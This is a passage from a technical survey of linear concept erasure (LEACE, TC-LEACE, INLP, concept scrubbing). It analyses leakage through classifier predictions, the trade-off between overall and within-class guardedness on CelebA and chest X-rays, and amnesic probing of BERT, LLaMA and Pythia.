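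The rounding greatly changes what guardedness means. When δ is above one half, the loss is −log δ for a correct answer and −log(1 − δ) for a wrong one, so V-information is the gain in accuracy over the best constant guess, multiplied by log(δ/(1 − δ)). The theorem therefore assumes that no linear threshold predicts the concept much more accurately than the best constant guess, and linear guardedness does not ensure this.

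In the earlier one-dimensional example, x is linearly guarded, although a threshold at zero identifies the class 90% of the time. If a downstream classifier predicts 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x, it predicts 1 for 90% of class A and 10% of class B. A logistic regression on this prediction can give class A a probability of 90% when the prediction is 1 and 10% when it is 0, which lowers the loss from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The V-information is therefore 0.53 bits for the binary prediction, compared with 0 for x itself.

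Logistic regression couldn't predict the concept from x itself because of the distances from zero, which the task prediction discards. The example is consistent with the theorem, since discretised models can already use the threshold on the original representation. An ordinary task classifier can produce such a prediction. If the task label happens to be 1 exactly when x is positive, any good task classifier puts its boundary at zero.

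Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a version for accuracy, which assumes that the two concept classes are equally common. Suppose a classifier selects a fraction a of the women and a fraction b of the men. Someone guessing gender from its decision can be right with probability ½ + |a − b|/2. If no linear classifier predicts gender with accuracy ½ + ε or more, then a and b must differ by less than 2ε. (The paper gives the bound as 4ε because it adds the differences for both decisions.) With ε = 0.02, the selection rates differ by less than 4 percentage points, however unevenly gender is distributed within each profession.

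The bound requires balanced classes. Suppose only 10% of the people are women, and a classifier selects half of the women and a tenth of the men. Guessing that everyone selected is a woman and everyone else is a man would be right 86% of the time, while always guessing "man" would be right 90% of the time. Measured by the accuracy of gender prediction, there would be no leakage, even though the selection rates differ by 40 points.

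### Four predicted classes can reveal the concept completely

A classifier with more than two classes can leak the concept even when no linear threshold detects it. Ravfogel and colleagues build a softmax classifier for the four clusters from the section on nonlinear classifiers, where the concept is the sign of x₁x₂. The classifier has one class per quadrant, with weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1) for some positive α.

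| Cluster | Concept | Scores for classes 1 to 4 | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Positive | 2α, 0, −2α, 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | Negative | 0, 2α, 0, −2α | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | Positive | −2α, 0, 2α, 0 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | Negative | 0, −2α, 0, 2α | 4 |

With α = 5, the classifier gives the correct quadrant a probability of 99.99%. A logistic regression on the predicted class, encoded as four numbers, can then recover the concept every time by giving positive weights to classes 1 and 3 and negative weights to classes 2 and 4. The V-information therefore rises from 0 to 1 bit.

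Each of the four scores has mean zero in both concept classes, so they are still linearly guarded. The leak comes from choosing the highest score, which is not a linear operation. The boundary between any two predicted classes is a straight line, but several such lines together can mark off a quadrant. A binary classifier can only divide the plane in half. Earlier papers, including *Null It Out*, had implied that a linear classifier trained after erasure could not leak the concept through its predictions. This holds for the scores but not for the chosen class. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote to *LEACE*, noting that stacking a second classifier on softmax probabilities is not a linear setup.

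The general theorem covers any data that flat boundaries through the origin can divide into regions with a single concept value each. For such data, there is a softmax classifier whose predictions carry as close to 1 bit about the concept as desired (with balanced concept classes). The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a vector θₖ perpendicular to each boundary k.
2. For each region, add up the vectors θₖ, with a plus sign if the region is on the positive side of boundary k and a minus sign if it is on the negative side.
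3. Multiply each sum by a large α and use it as the weight vector for that region's class.

To see why this works, compare the scores of two regions at a point in the first. Boundaries that have both regions on the same side contribute equally to both scores and cancel. Each remaining boundary adds 2α|θₖ·x| in favour of the correct region. The correct region therefore has the highest score, and increasing α pushes its probability towards 1. (The theorem is stated for K boundaries and K classes, but the construction needs one class per region, and two lines already make four regions.)

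The theorem shows only that some classifier leaks the concept. A classifier trained to predict professions leaks gender in this way only if its predictions correlate with gender.

### Gender in predicted professions

Ravfogel and colleagues tested both results on BERT vectors of the biographies, which they reduced to 256 dimensions and edited with R-LACE. New logistic regressions predicted gender from the edited vectors less than 2 points more accurately than the majority guess. The researchers then estimated, on held-out data, how much V-information about gender a logistic regression could extract from three sources:

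- the unedited vectors
- the predictions of a classifier trained to distinguish two professions, such as physician and nurse
- the predictions of a classifier trained to make gender as easy as possible to predict from its output, with no regard for professions

The results for the two-valued case are averages over 15 pairs of professions. The unedited vectors carried the most information about gender. The classifier trained to leak gender still leaked some, which indicates that the R-LACE solution did not generalise perfectly to new data. The ordinary profession classifiers leaked significantly less.

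For the multiclass case, the researchers trained only the leaking kind of classifier, with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 classes. Four to eight classes were enough to recover gender almost completely. This confirms that real data, like the four-cluster example, can be divided up in ways that reveal gender. But a softmax classifier trained jointly with a logistic regression on top of it is a small neural network with one hidden layer, and such networks predict gender from linearly guarded vectors anyway. The experiment doesn't measure how much an ordinary classifier of many professions reveals about gender.

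### Profession accuracy and the gap between women and men

Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's last-layer vectors with LEACE, then used an ordinary logistic regression to predict professions. They measured fairness as in the INLP experiment, taking the root mean square over professions of the true-positive-rate gap, which is the difference between women and men in how often the classifier correctly identifies their profession.

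| Vectors | Profession classifier | Accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fitted to the original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | Not refitted | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE | Refitted to the edited vectors | 78.1% | 0.158 |

(The paper's description of the middle row is ambiguous, but its contrast with a refitted classifier implies that this row uses the original one.)

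Without refitting, LEACE reduced the gap by more than half and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. The original classifier had been more likely to recognise women in professions with many women. This tendency became much weaker, with the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women falling from 0.867 to 0.392.

Refitting the classifier recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. Both rows use the same edited vectors, so only the classifier's weights explain the difference. The vectors are guarded on the fitting data, so every profession score on that data has the same mean for women and men, whichever classifier computes it. Linear guardedness evidently does not determine the true-positive-rate gap. Anyone who trains a new classifier on the edited vectors should expect a gap closer to 0.158 than to 0.084.

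Equal mean scores still allow such a gap in true-positive rates for two reasons. First, a true-positive rate depends on which score is highest for each example, not on the average score. Second, the gap is between women and men in the same profession, whereas linear guardedness requires equal means only between all women and all men. When gender and profession are correlated, making the overall means equal can make the means within professions differ.

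### Why overall and within-class guardedness conflict

He and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem for a two-valued task label y and a two-valued concept z. If y and z are correlated, and a representation linearly guards z both overall and within each task class, then linear classifiers cannot use that representation to predict y at all.

The proof uses the law of total covariance. Let q be the share of examples with y = 1. In task class w, let μ_w be the mean representation, ρ_w the share of examples with z = 1, and c_w the covariance between the representation and z. An example's deviation from the overall mean has two parts, its deviation from its task class's mean and the deviation of that mean from the overall one. The same is true of its concept label. Multiplying the two deviations and averaging gives four products. Two of them vanish because deviations from a class's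 own mean average to zero, which leaves

Σxz = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

The first two terms are the average covariance within the task classes. The last term is the part that comes from the task label. It is non-zero if the classes have different means and different shares of the concept.

Linear guardedness requires Σxz = 0. If the last term is not zero, the first two must cancel it, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero, and the concept is linearly detectable within at least one task class. If c₀, c₁ and Σxz are all zero and the task and concept are correlated, then μ₁ = μ₀, so no linear classifier can predict the task better than a constant guess.

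An invented set of X-rays illustrates the conflict. The task label is whether the patient has a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the concept is whether the image shows a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. The first coordinate records the diagnosis, and the second records whether a tube is present.

| Pneumothorax | Tube | Share of images | Original | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
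|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) |
| Yes | No | 10% | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) |
| No | Yes | 10% | (0, 1) | (−0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |
| No | No | 40% | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |

After LEACE, the images with a tube and those without have the same mean, (0.5, 0.5). But among patients with pneumothorax, the images with a tube are now at 0.7 on the first coordinate and those without are at 1.3. Originally this coordinate was the same for both. LEACE had to separate them, because 80% of the images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 20% of the others, and the first coordinate would otherwise have had a higher mean for images with a tube. (The last column belongs to a method that aims at guardedness within the task classes instead.)

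The theorem applies to any eraser that achieves the goal, however it is constructed. This includes mean projection, full-rank SAL and SPLINCE, the eraser by Holstege and colleagues that preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label. If that covariance is non-zero, preserving it keeps μ₁ and μ₀ different, which guarantees that some of the concept remains detectable within a task class.

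Nonlinear erasure has the same conflict. Suppose the whole distribution of the edited vectors is the same for both values of z. He and colleagues proved that if y and z are correlated, no score computed from those vectors can be both informative about y and independent of z within each task class. Researchers in fair classification already knew this result as the incompatibility of independence and separation.

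Even when the task and the concept are uncorrelated, the concept can still be detectable within a task class. For example, let the task label y and the concept z be independent coin flips, and let the representation record only whether they match. The representation is independent of z, but anyone who also knows y can work out z with certainty. After LEACE, the concept stays linearly detectable within a task class whenever c_w is non-zero and not parallel to Σxz, whether or not the task and the concept are correlated.

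### How much task accuracy overall guardedness costs

The forced shift between the concept groups also makes the task harder for linear classifiers. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 to the first coordinate of the invented X-rays, LEACE still shifts that coordinate by the same amounts, because the second coordinate reveals the tube exactly. The table gives the AUROC of the first coordinate as a score for pneumothorax for each kind of pair, where a pair is one image with pneumothorax and one without.

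| Image with pneumothorax | Image without | Share of pairs | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | No tube | 64% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Tube | Tube | 16% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| No tube | No tube | 16% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| No tube | Tube | 4% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| All pairs | | 100% | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The shift affects only pairs in which exactly one image has a tube. It makes the most common kind of pair harder to rank correctly and the rarest kind easier, so the overall AUROC falls.

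He and colleagues derive the general formula. They measure the association between task and concept by β, the share of examples with y = 1 among those with z = 1 minus the corresponding share among those with z = 0. In the invented data, β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose the task scores are Gaussian with equal variance in all four groups, and the two task classes are Δ standard deviations apart within each concept group. After overall guarding, the AUROC for pairs that follow the association is

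Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

For pairs that go against it, 1 − β becomes 1 + β. As β approaches 1, the first kind of pair becomes impossible to rank better than chance.

Researchers can measure every quantity in the formula before erasing the concept, so they can estimate in advance how much task performance will drop. The estimate applies only to linear task classifiers, because a nonlinear one may be able to undo the shift.

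### TC-LEACE: erasing the concept within each task class

He and colleagues' alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), removes c₀ and c₁ and leaves the part of the covariance that passes through the task label. Its formula differs from LEACE only in the projection:

r(x) = x − W⁺Q_C W(x − m)

Here Q_C is the orthogonal projection onto the span of Wc₀ and Wc₁, the directions in which the whitened representation covaries with the concept within a task class. As with LEACE, the projection leaves these vectors unchanged, so the edit subtracts c₀ and c₁ completely.

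TC-LEACE is LEACE applied to a different label, which has one coordinate for each of the two task classes. Each coordinate equals z − ρ_w for examples in its class and 0 for all others. Because LEACE is optimal, TC-LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change of any affine eraser that guards the concept within both task classes. It removes at most two dimensions, while LEACE removes one.

Fitting TC-LEACE requires both labels for every example, but the result is a single affine map that can be applied without either label. He and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that fits a separate LEACE map for each task class and uses a predicted task label to choose between them.

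The covariance that remains after TC-LEACE is

Cov(r(X), z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) × Cov(r(X), y)

This is the covariance that would remain if the representation were related to the concept only through the task. In the invented X-rays without noise, TC-LEACE moves images with the same diagnosis to the same point, whether or not they have a tube. The second coordinate becomes 0.8 for pneumothorax and 0.2 otherwise, the share of patients with that diagnosis who have a tube. A linear classifier can still predict the tube correctly 80% of the time, but someone who knew only the diagnosis could do the same. With the noise added, TC-LEACE leaves the first coordinate unchanged, so its AUROC for pneumothorax stays at 0.92.

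He and colleagues call a guess based on the task label alone *imputation*. For two-valued labels, its highest possible AUROC is ½ + |β|/2, or 0.8 in the example. They use *conditional leakage* for the information about the concept that the representation adds beyond the task label. To measure this, they train a probe on both the edited vector and the task label, then compute its AUROC only over pairs of examples with the same task label. Imputation scores 0.5 on this measure.

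### Results on 85 pairs of face attributes

For CelebA, the researchers paired attributes of the photographed faces, using one as the task and the other as the concept. Across the 85 pairs, |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684, with the highest value for smiling and high cheekbones. Most associations were weak, and |β| averaged 0.226 even in the strongest third of pairs.

After LEACE, the conditional AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the image model. Each value comes from a logistic regression or a neural network with two hidden layers, whichever did better on validation data. LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage, measured as AUROC above 0.5. Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear. On CLIP vectors, a logistic regression given the task label reached only 0.579, although it reached 0.619 for the third of pairs with the strongest association. The theorem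 predicts that this leakage increases with the association.

Nonlinear probes could still detect the concept after TC-LEACE, too. Their conditional AUROC was only 0.004 to 0.009 lower than after LEACE. The larger benefit was in task accuracy, as the following AUROC losses for linear task classifiers show. These losses count only the contribution of pairs that differ in the concept.

| CelebA pairs | Loss with LEACE | Change with TC-LEACE |
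|---|---|---|
| All 85 | 0.011 to 0.014 | 0.0065 to 0.0071 less |
| Strongest third | 0.031 to 0.039 | 0.020 to 0.022 less |
| Weakest third | close to zero | 0.0003 to 0.0009 more |

The small disadvantage in the weakest third is consistent with TC-LEACE removing up to two dimensions instead of one. Over all the pairs, the improvement did not pass the test the researchers had chosen before the main experiment. Correcting for multiple tests raised the p-values from 0.014–0.039 to 0.056–0.109. The evidence that TC-LEACE helps on CelebA is therefore mainly descriptive and limited to strongly associated pairs.

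The formula for the loss caused by LEACE uses only measurements made before erasure. It explained 92% to 96% of the variation in this loss between pairs, with an average error of about 0.003. But it greatly overestimated the loss for neural task classifiers, which was less than 0.002 on average.

### Results on chest X-rays

The second dataset has a much stronger association and a more realistic reason for erasure. A hospital might want to share vectors of X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, without disclosing which patients had a chest tube. Of the 19,237 images, 3,196 show pneumothorax, 1,423 show a tube, and 1,253 show both. About 88% of the images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others, so β is about 0.77. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.886.

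The main results use vectors from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. All figures are AUROCs on patients whose images were not used to fit the eraser or the probes.

| Prediction | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, over all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
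| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

The third and fourth rows use the probe selected on validation data. TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the linear task performance that LEACE had removed, and conditional leakage was almost the same for both erasers. Neither eraser prevented a nonlinear probe from detecting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

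About 73% of the linear classifier's loss with LEACE came from pairs in which only one image had a tube, as the theory predicts. Before erasure, the classifier distinguished treated pneumothoraces from images with neither condition better than it distinguished untreated ones, partly because the tube served as a shortcut. After LEACE, its AUROC was 0.194 lower for treated pneumothoraces than for untreated ones, which could matter clinically. TC-LEACE did not cause this reversal. It also had a higher AUROC than LEACE on images without a tube (0.854 compared with 0.808), so its advantage does not come only from preserving the shortcut.

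#### Sampling error in the small group

The logistic regression's conditional AUROC was slightly higher after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, and the increase occurred only among patients without pneumothorax. Tubes are so rare in this group that TC-LEACE estimated one of its two directions from about 100 images with a tube.

To reduce sampling error, the researchers also fitted both erasers on the vectors to be released, including those from the test images. After LEACE, a logistic regression given the diagnosis still reached 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. After TC-LEACE, the figures were 0.502 and 0.483. This supports the theorem's prediction that some leakage remains after LEACE even without sampling error. The neural probe's conditional AUROC was also lower with TC-LEACE, at 0.655 compared with 0.740. A hospital that has both labels for every image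 it releases could fit the eraser this way, but the gain would not extend to new patients.

#### Why a test over all patients can mislead

A hospital that tested only over all patients would draw the wrong conclusion about both erasers. After LEACE, the probe's AUROC for the tube was 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone provides. But the conditional AUROC was 0.771, so the vectors still contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. An overall AUROC above the level of imputation proves conditional leakage, but a lower one doesn't rule it out. TC-LEACE would also appear leakier than LEACE on this test, because it deliberately leaves the tube's association with the diagnosis in place.

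LEACE left that association in the vectors but made it harder for linear classifiers to use. The scores of a neural network trained to detect pneumothorax on the LEACE-edited vectors ranked images by the presence of a tube with an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.569 for the linear task classifier's scores. Whether a task prediction reveals the concept therefore depends on how well the classifier recovers the task.

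Erasers that use each image's concept label can make the concept easier for a neural probe to detect. He et al. tested one that regresses the vectors on the concept label and subtracts the fitted part, which is the same edit as Oracle LEACE apart from a constant shift. It raised the probe's conditional AUROC above its level on the unedited vectors for all three image models they tried, with the largest increase from 0.803 to 0.946.

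### Which goal suits which use

Overall guardedness suits cases where the average score should not differ between groups, even if the task label does. For example, an employer might want a screening score with the same mean for women and men because the task labels come from biased past hiring decisions. TC-LEACE would preserve that bias as part of the legitimate association between concept and task label. Overall guardedness also suits experiments on whether a network uses a concept, since TC-LEACE would leave part of the concept linearly detectable. However, overall guardedness reduces linear task accuracy more as the association grows, and it does not protect against someone who also has the task labels.

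Guardedness within task classes suits cases where the recipient is allowed to know or predict the task label. The hospital has agreed to reveal the diagnosis, so hiding what the diagnosis implies about treatment reduces accuracy without protecting anything the hospital meant to keep secret. Guardedness within classes also suits cases where medical differences between groups reflect real differences in how common a disease is. It is closer to fairness measures that compare people with the same true label, such as the true-positive-rate gap, although equal mean scores within a profession do not guarantee equal true-positive rates.

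The choice between LEACE and TC-LEACE matters mainly when the task label and the concept are strongly associated. When the association is weak, LEACE reduces task accuracy only a little, and TC-LEACE can be slightly worse. TC-LEACE also needs enough examples of every combination of task label and concept, because it estimates a separate direction for each task class. In the X-rays, the rarest combination was a tube without pneumothorax, which appeared in only 170 images.

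## Erasure inside a running network

The probes and task classifiers described so far were separate models that researchers trained on edited vectors. A network's own later layers can also take edited vectors as input, so researchers can test whether the network uses a concept by erasing it at one layer, running the remaining layers with their weights unchanged, and measuring how much worse the output becomes.

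A probe shows only that a concept is readable at a layer. Worse output after erasure suggests that the network also uses the concept, but only if the edit changed nothing else. This is the hardest claim to support, because every eraser also changes features that correlate with the concept, and the later layers receive vectors unlike any in training.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. They tested six linguistic properties in BERT, including part of speech and syntactic dependency (a word's grammatical relation to another word in the sentence). They erased each property with INLP, which projects out the directions used by a series of classifiers, and then measured how accurately BERT predicted words.

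The design includes two controls. The first removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this lowers accuracy as much as erasing the concept does, the loss of the concept doesn't explain the drop. The second gives the correct concept labels back to the edited network. If accuracy stays low, the edit must have destroyed something besides the concept.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three of the properties and compared three erasers. The table gives BERT's accuracy in predicting words that were not hidden in the input. Without any edit, this accuracy was 94.1%.

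| Edit | Dependency, 41 classes | Fine part of speech, 45 classes | Coarse part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random, as many directions as mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random, as many directions as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

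For dependency and fine part of speech, INLP did less damage than removing random directions, so its drop can't be attributed to losing the concept. INLP made 779 projections for dependency and 765 for fine part of speech. BERT's vectors have only 768 coordinates, so removing that many random directions deletes nearly everything. In the 2021 results, INLP had done more damage than its random control for all three properties, by 5, 44 and 28 percentage points. The repetition needed more projections, and this reversed the comparison for two of the properties.

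Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions, and removing the same number of random directions hardly affected accuracy. The drop in accuracy therefore comes from the particular directions they removed. Both methods delete the same linear information, yet accuracy was 3 to 7 points lower after mean projection, so this difference must come from the other changes that its larger edit made.

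The control with restored labels is harder to interpret. With the labels added, accuracy reached 96.6% to 96.8% after LEACE and 87.1% to 96.6% after INLP, which suggests that INLP destroyed more information unrelated to the concept. But the LEACE figures exceed the unedited network's 94.1%, so the labels supplied more than LEACE had removed. Adding the labels also required changing the network in a way that, without the labels, reduced accuracy after LEACE to about 1% or less, so the size of the recovery is uninformative.

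Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also broke down the results for coarse part of speech by word type. After LEACE, accuracy fell by 68 points for determiners such as "the" and 60 points for conjunctions, but not at all for verbs. This pattern is plausible for a network that uses part of speech, because function words like these depend heavily on grammar. The round percentages (80% accuracy on conjunctions before the edit, for example) suggest that some types had only a few examples.

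*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applies the same kind of test to networks that process recordings of brain activity. It removes random directions as a control, and adds a better one by fitting the eraser in the same way to shuffled labels. Shuffled labels have no real relationship to the recordings, so this eraser's effect shows how much damage comes from fitting to noise.

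The same work also refits a probe after each erasure and requires its score to be below 35% of the original score, or below 0.02 if that is higher, with a small adjustment for very weak probes. If the original score was 0.6, an eraser that leaves a score of 0.2 would pass. An unchanged output would then be ambiguous, because the network might have used what remained of the concept.

### Which layer depends on part of speech

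In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT, erasing 18 part-of-speech tags at every layer, one layer at a time. They used tagged sentences from the English Universal Dependencies dataset and gave every piece of a word the whole word's tag. After erasing the tags at a layer, they ran the rest of BERT and measured the accuracy and loss of its word predictions.

With INLP, the damage was greatest at layer 6, which would suggest that BERT relies on part of speech mainly in the middle of the network. With LEACE, the effect was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. INLP's peak at layer 6 may instead reflect BERT's sensitivity at that layer to losing the 360 dimensions that INLP removed. The random control can't test this explanation because it removed only 18 dimensions, close to LEACE's 17 but far fewer than INLP's 360.

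Belrose and colleagues concluded that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. They also noted that linear probes detect part of speech best at earlier layers, so erasing a concept may not do the most damage at the layer where it is easiest to detect.

The late peak might also arise because fewer layers remain after a late edit to recover the tag. BERT has 12 layers, so many remain after an edit at layer 3 but almost none after an edit at layer 11. A small effect at an early layer could mean that BERT doesn't use the tag there, or that it uses the tag but can recover it later. Erasing at a single layer can't distinguish these two possibilities.

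*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* also applies the energy-matched test to every layer of BERT. The table gives the relative collapse of distances within minimal pairs after LEACE, and adds other layers and concepts to the earlier result for negation at layer 11.

| Erased concept | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.068 | 0.099 |
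| Sentiment | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The random edits changed the distances by less than 0.01 on average in every case, so the effect is specific to the erased directions. The effect is larger in the later layers, as with part of speech. But the distances compare vectors inside BERT, not its outputs. They show that the erased direction contains part of the difference between the sentences, which is closer to showing that the concept is readable than that BERT uses it.

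A set of behavioural tasks tests more directly whether the network uses the concept, and 8 of its 11 specificity checks passed. In one that failed, BERT had to fill in "not" or "never" in template sentences, and its accuracy before the edit was 96.3%. The paper attributes the failure to the task being too easy to show a drop. However, accuracy had room to fall from 96.3%, so the result may mean that BERT can fill in negation without the erased direction.

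In another failed check, erasing negation lowered accuracy on an inference task from 59% to 45.7% at layer 6, but slightly improved results on average across the deeper layers. The paper presents the whole analysis only as supporting evidence.

### How later layers recover an erased concept

A guarded layer has equal class means, and any affine map keeps them equal. A nonlinear layer can make them differ, which turns a nonlinear trace of the concept into one that a linear probe can detect. In the earlier example, the four clusters are at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the concept is the sign of x₁x₂. If the next layer contains a unit that adds the two coordinates and replaces negative results with zero, its output is 2 for the cluster at (1, 1) and 0 for the other three. The average output is therefore 1 in the positive class and 0 in the negative class, and a linear probe on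 this unit can classify 75% of the examples correctly.

Attention can restore the concept even when the edited vector contains no such trace. Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most language models, copies information between positions in a text. Suppose each word's vector has one coordinate for the word's own class and another for the class of the next word, and that the classes of neighbouring words are independent. An eraser for the word's own class sets the first coordinate to a constant at every position. It leaves the second unchanged because that coordinate has no covariance with the word's own class. An attention layer can then copy the previous word's second coordinate, which holds the current word's class, and make that class linearly readable again.

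*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* uses a similar idea to explain why fine-tuning changes more layers in some types of network than in others. In a network with bidirectional attention, later layers can partly correct a disturbed vector by attending to undisturbed positions. The paper presents this explanation as a heuristic and does not derive it.

Experiments on image classifiers provide direct evidence that information moves away from where it entered. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) ran each classifier on an original picture and on a copy without some visual cue, such as the background behind a bird. One layer at a time, they replaced the vectors at the cue's original location with those from the copy, then continued the computation. This method addresses the same question about later layers, although it is not affine erasure, since each edit needs a second picture.

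They measured how much of the cue's effect the replacement reversed. If s is the score of the originally predicted class, the measure is

(s for the original − s after the replacement) / (s for the original − s for the copy)

The measure is 1 if replacing those vectors has the same effect as removing the cue from the picture, and 0 if it has no effect. Wang and Lu call a cue locked in when the measure falls below a threshold and stays there for several layers. They tested a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a transformer (ViT-B/16) on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two misleading cues. Depth is measured as a fraction of the whole network.

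| Pictures | Network | Pairs where the cue locked in | Median depth of lock-in | Worst-group accuracy gained by correcting before lock-in instead of after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 7.4 points |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 | 8.6 points |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 6.1 points |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 | 7.0 points |

In 80% to 89% of the pairs, the difference between the two runs spread beyond the cue's location before the replacement stopped working. The researchers trained a small model to choose a layer between these two points for each picture and reconstruct the vectors there without the cue. Averaged over both networks, this raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. Using the best single layer for all pictures gave 91.4% and 73.9%.

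On lock-in, Wang and Lu show only that an edit at the original location stops working. An eraser that edits every location could still remove the cue at a deeper layer. If editing one location, or one layer, doesn't change the output, that is weak evidence that the network ignores the cue.

### Concept scrubbing

To prevent recovery by later layers, Belrose and colleagues erased the concept at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. It fits the erasers in order:

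1. Compute the vectors that enter the first layer, for all the fitting data.
2. Fit LEACE to these vectors and the concept labels.
3. Apply the eraser, and run the layer on the edited vectors.
4. Fit the next eraser to the resulting vectors, and continue to the last layer.

A simpler approach would run the unedited network once, fit an eraser at each layer independently, and then apply all the erasers together. Belrose and colleagues warn that this may not fully erase the concept, though they don't report how much of it remains. This can happen because editing one layer changes the vectors at all later layers. An eraser fitted to the original vectors makes their cross-covariance with the label zero, but the edited network produces vectors with a different cross-covariance.

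For example, let p and q each be 1 or −1 at random, and let the concept z be their product. The first layer outputs the vector (z, p, q), and the second layer computes two numbers from it, z and max(0, p + q) − z/2. In the unedited network, the second number has a mean of 0.5 in both classes, because the class differences in its two terms cancel. An eraser fitted to the second layer of the unedited network therefore removes only the first number.

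Turning on the eraser at the first layer sets z to zero and leaves p and q unchanged. The second number then becomes max(0, p + q), with a mean of 1 when z = 1 and 0 when z = −1. The independently fitted eraser leaves this number in place, and a linear probe can predict the concept from it with 75% accuracy. Fitting the erasers in sequence avoids the error because the second eraser is computed from the vectors that the edited network produces.

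Sequential fitting takes more storage or more computation. The researchers stored every example's vectors at the current layer, which required up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing the vectors from the start for each layer would avoid this storage, but the computation would grow with the square of the number of layers.

#### Part of speech in LLaMA and Pythia

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from Meta's LLaMA models and EleutherAI's Pythia models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the preceding text. They used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4.2 million for evaluation. An automatic tagger labelled the parts of speech. They placed each eraser at the input of a transformer block, just after the step that normalises the vectors.

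The experiment had two baselines. One was full-rank SAL, which erases the tags with an orthogonal projection. The other erased the same number of random directions at every layer, with new directions chosen for each batch.

The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and each extra bit means the model gave the actual text half as much probability per byte. The last column is for a baseline that predicts tokens using only how common each one is, without any context.

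| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

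Random erasure had little effect, while scrubbing part of speech made every model much worse. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They describe LEACE as more surgical than SAL because it did less damage in all seven models, and add that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech.

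The same reasoning applies to LEACE. At the first layer, both methods remove the same linear information about the tags, yet LLaMA 7B loses about 1.5 bits more with SAL. If damage other than the loss of the concept can cost that much, some of LEACE's increase may have the same cause. (SAL also had no constant b in this experiment, so it shifted the mean of the vectors. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of the oblique projection from the benefit of keeping the mean in place.)

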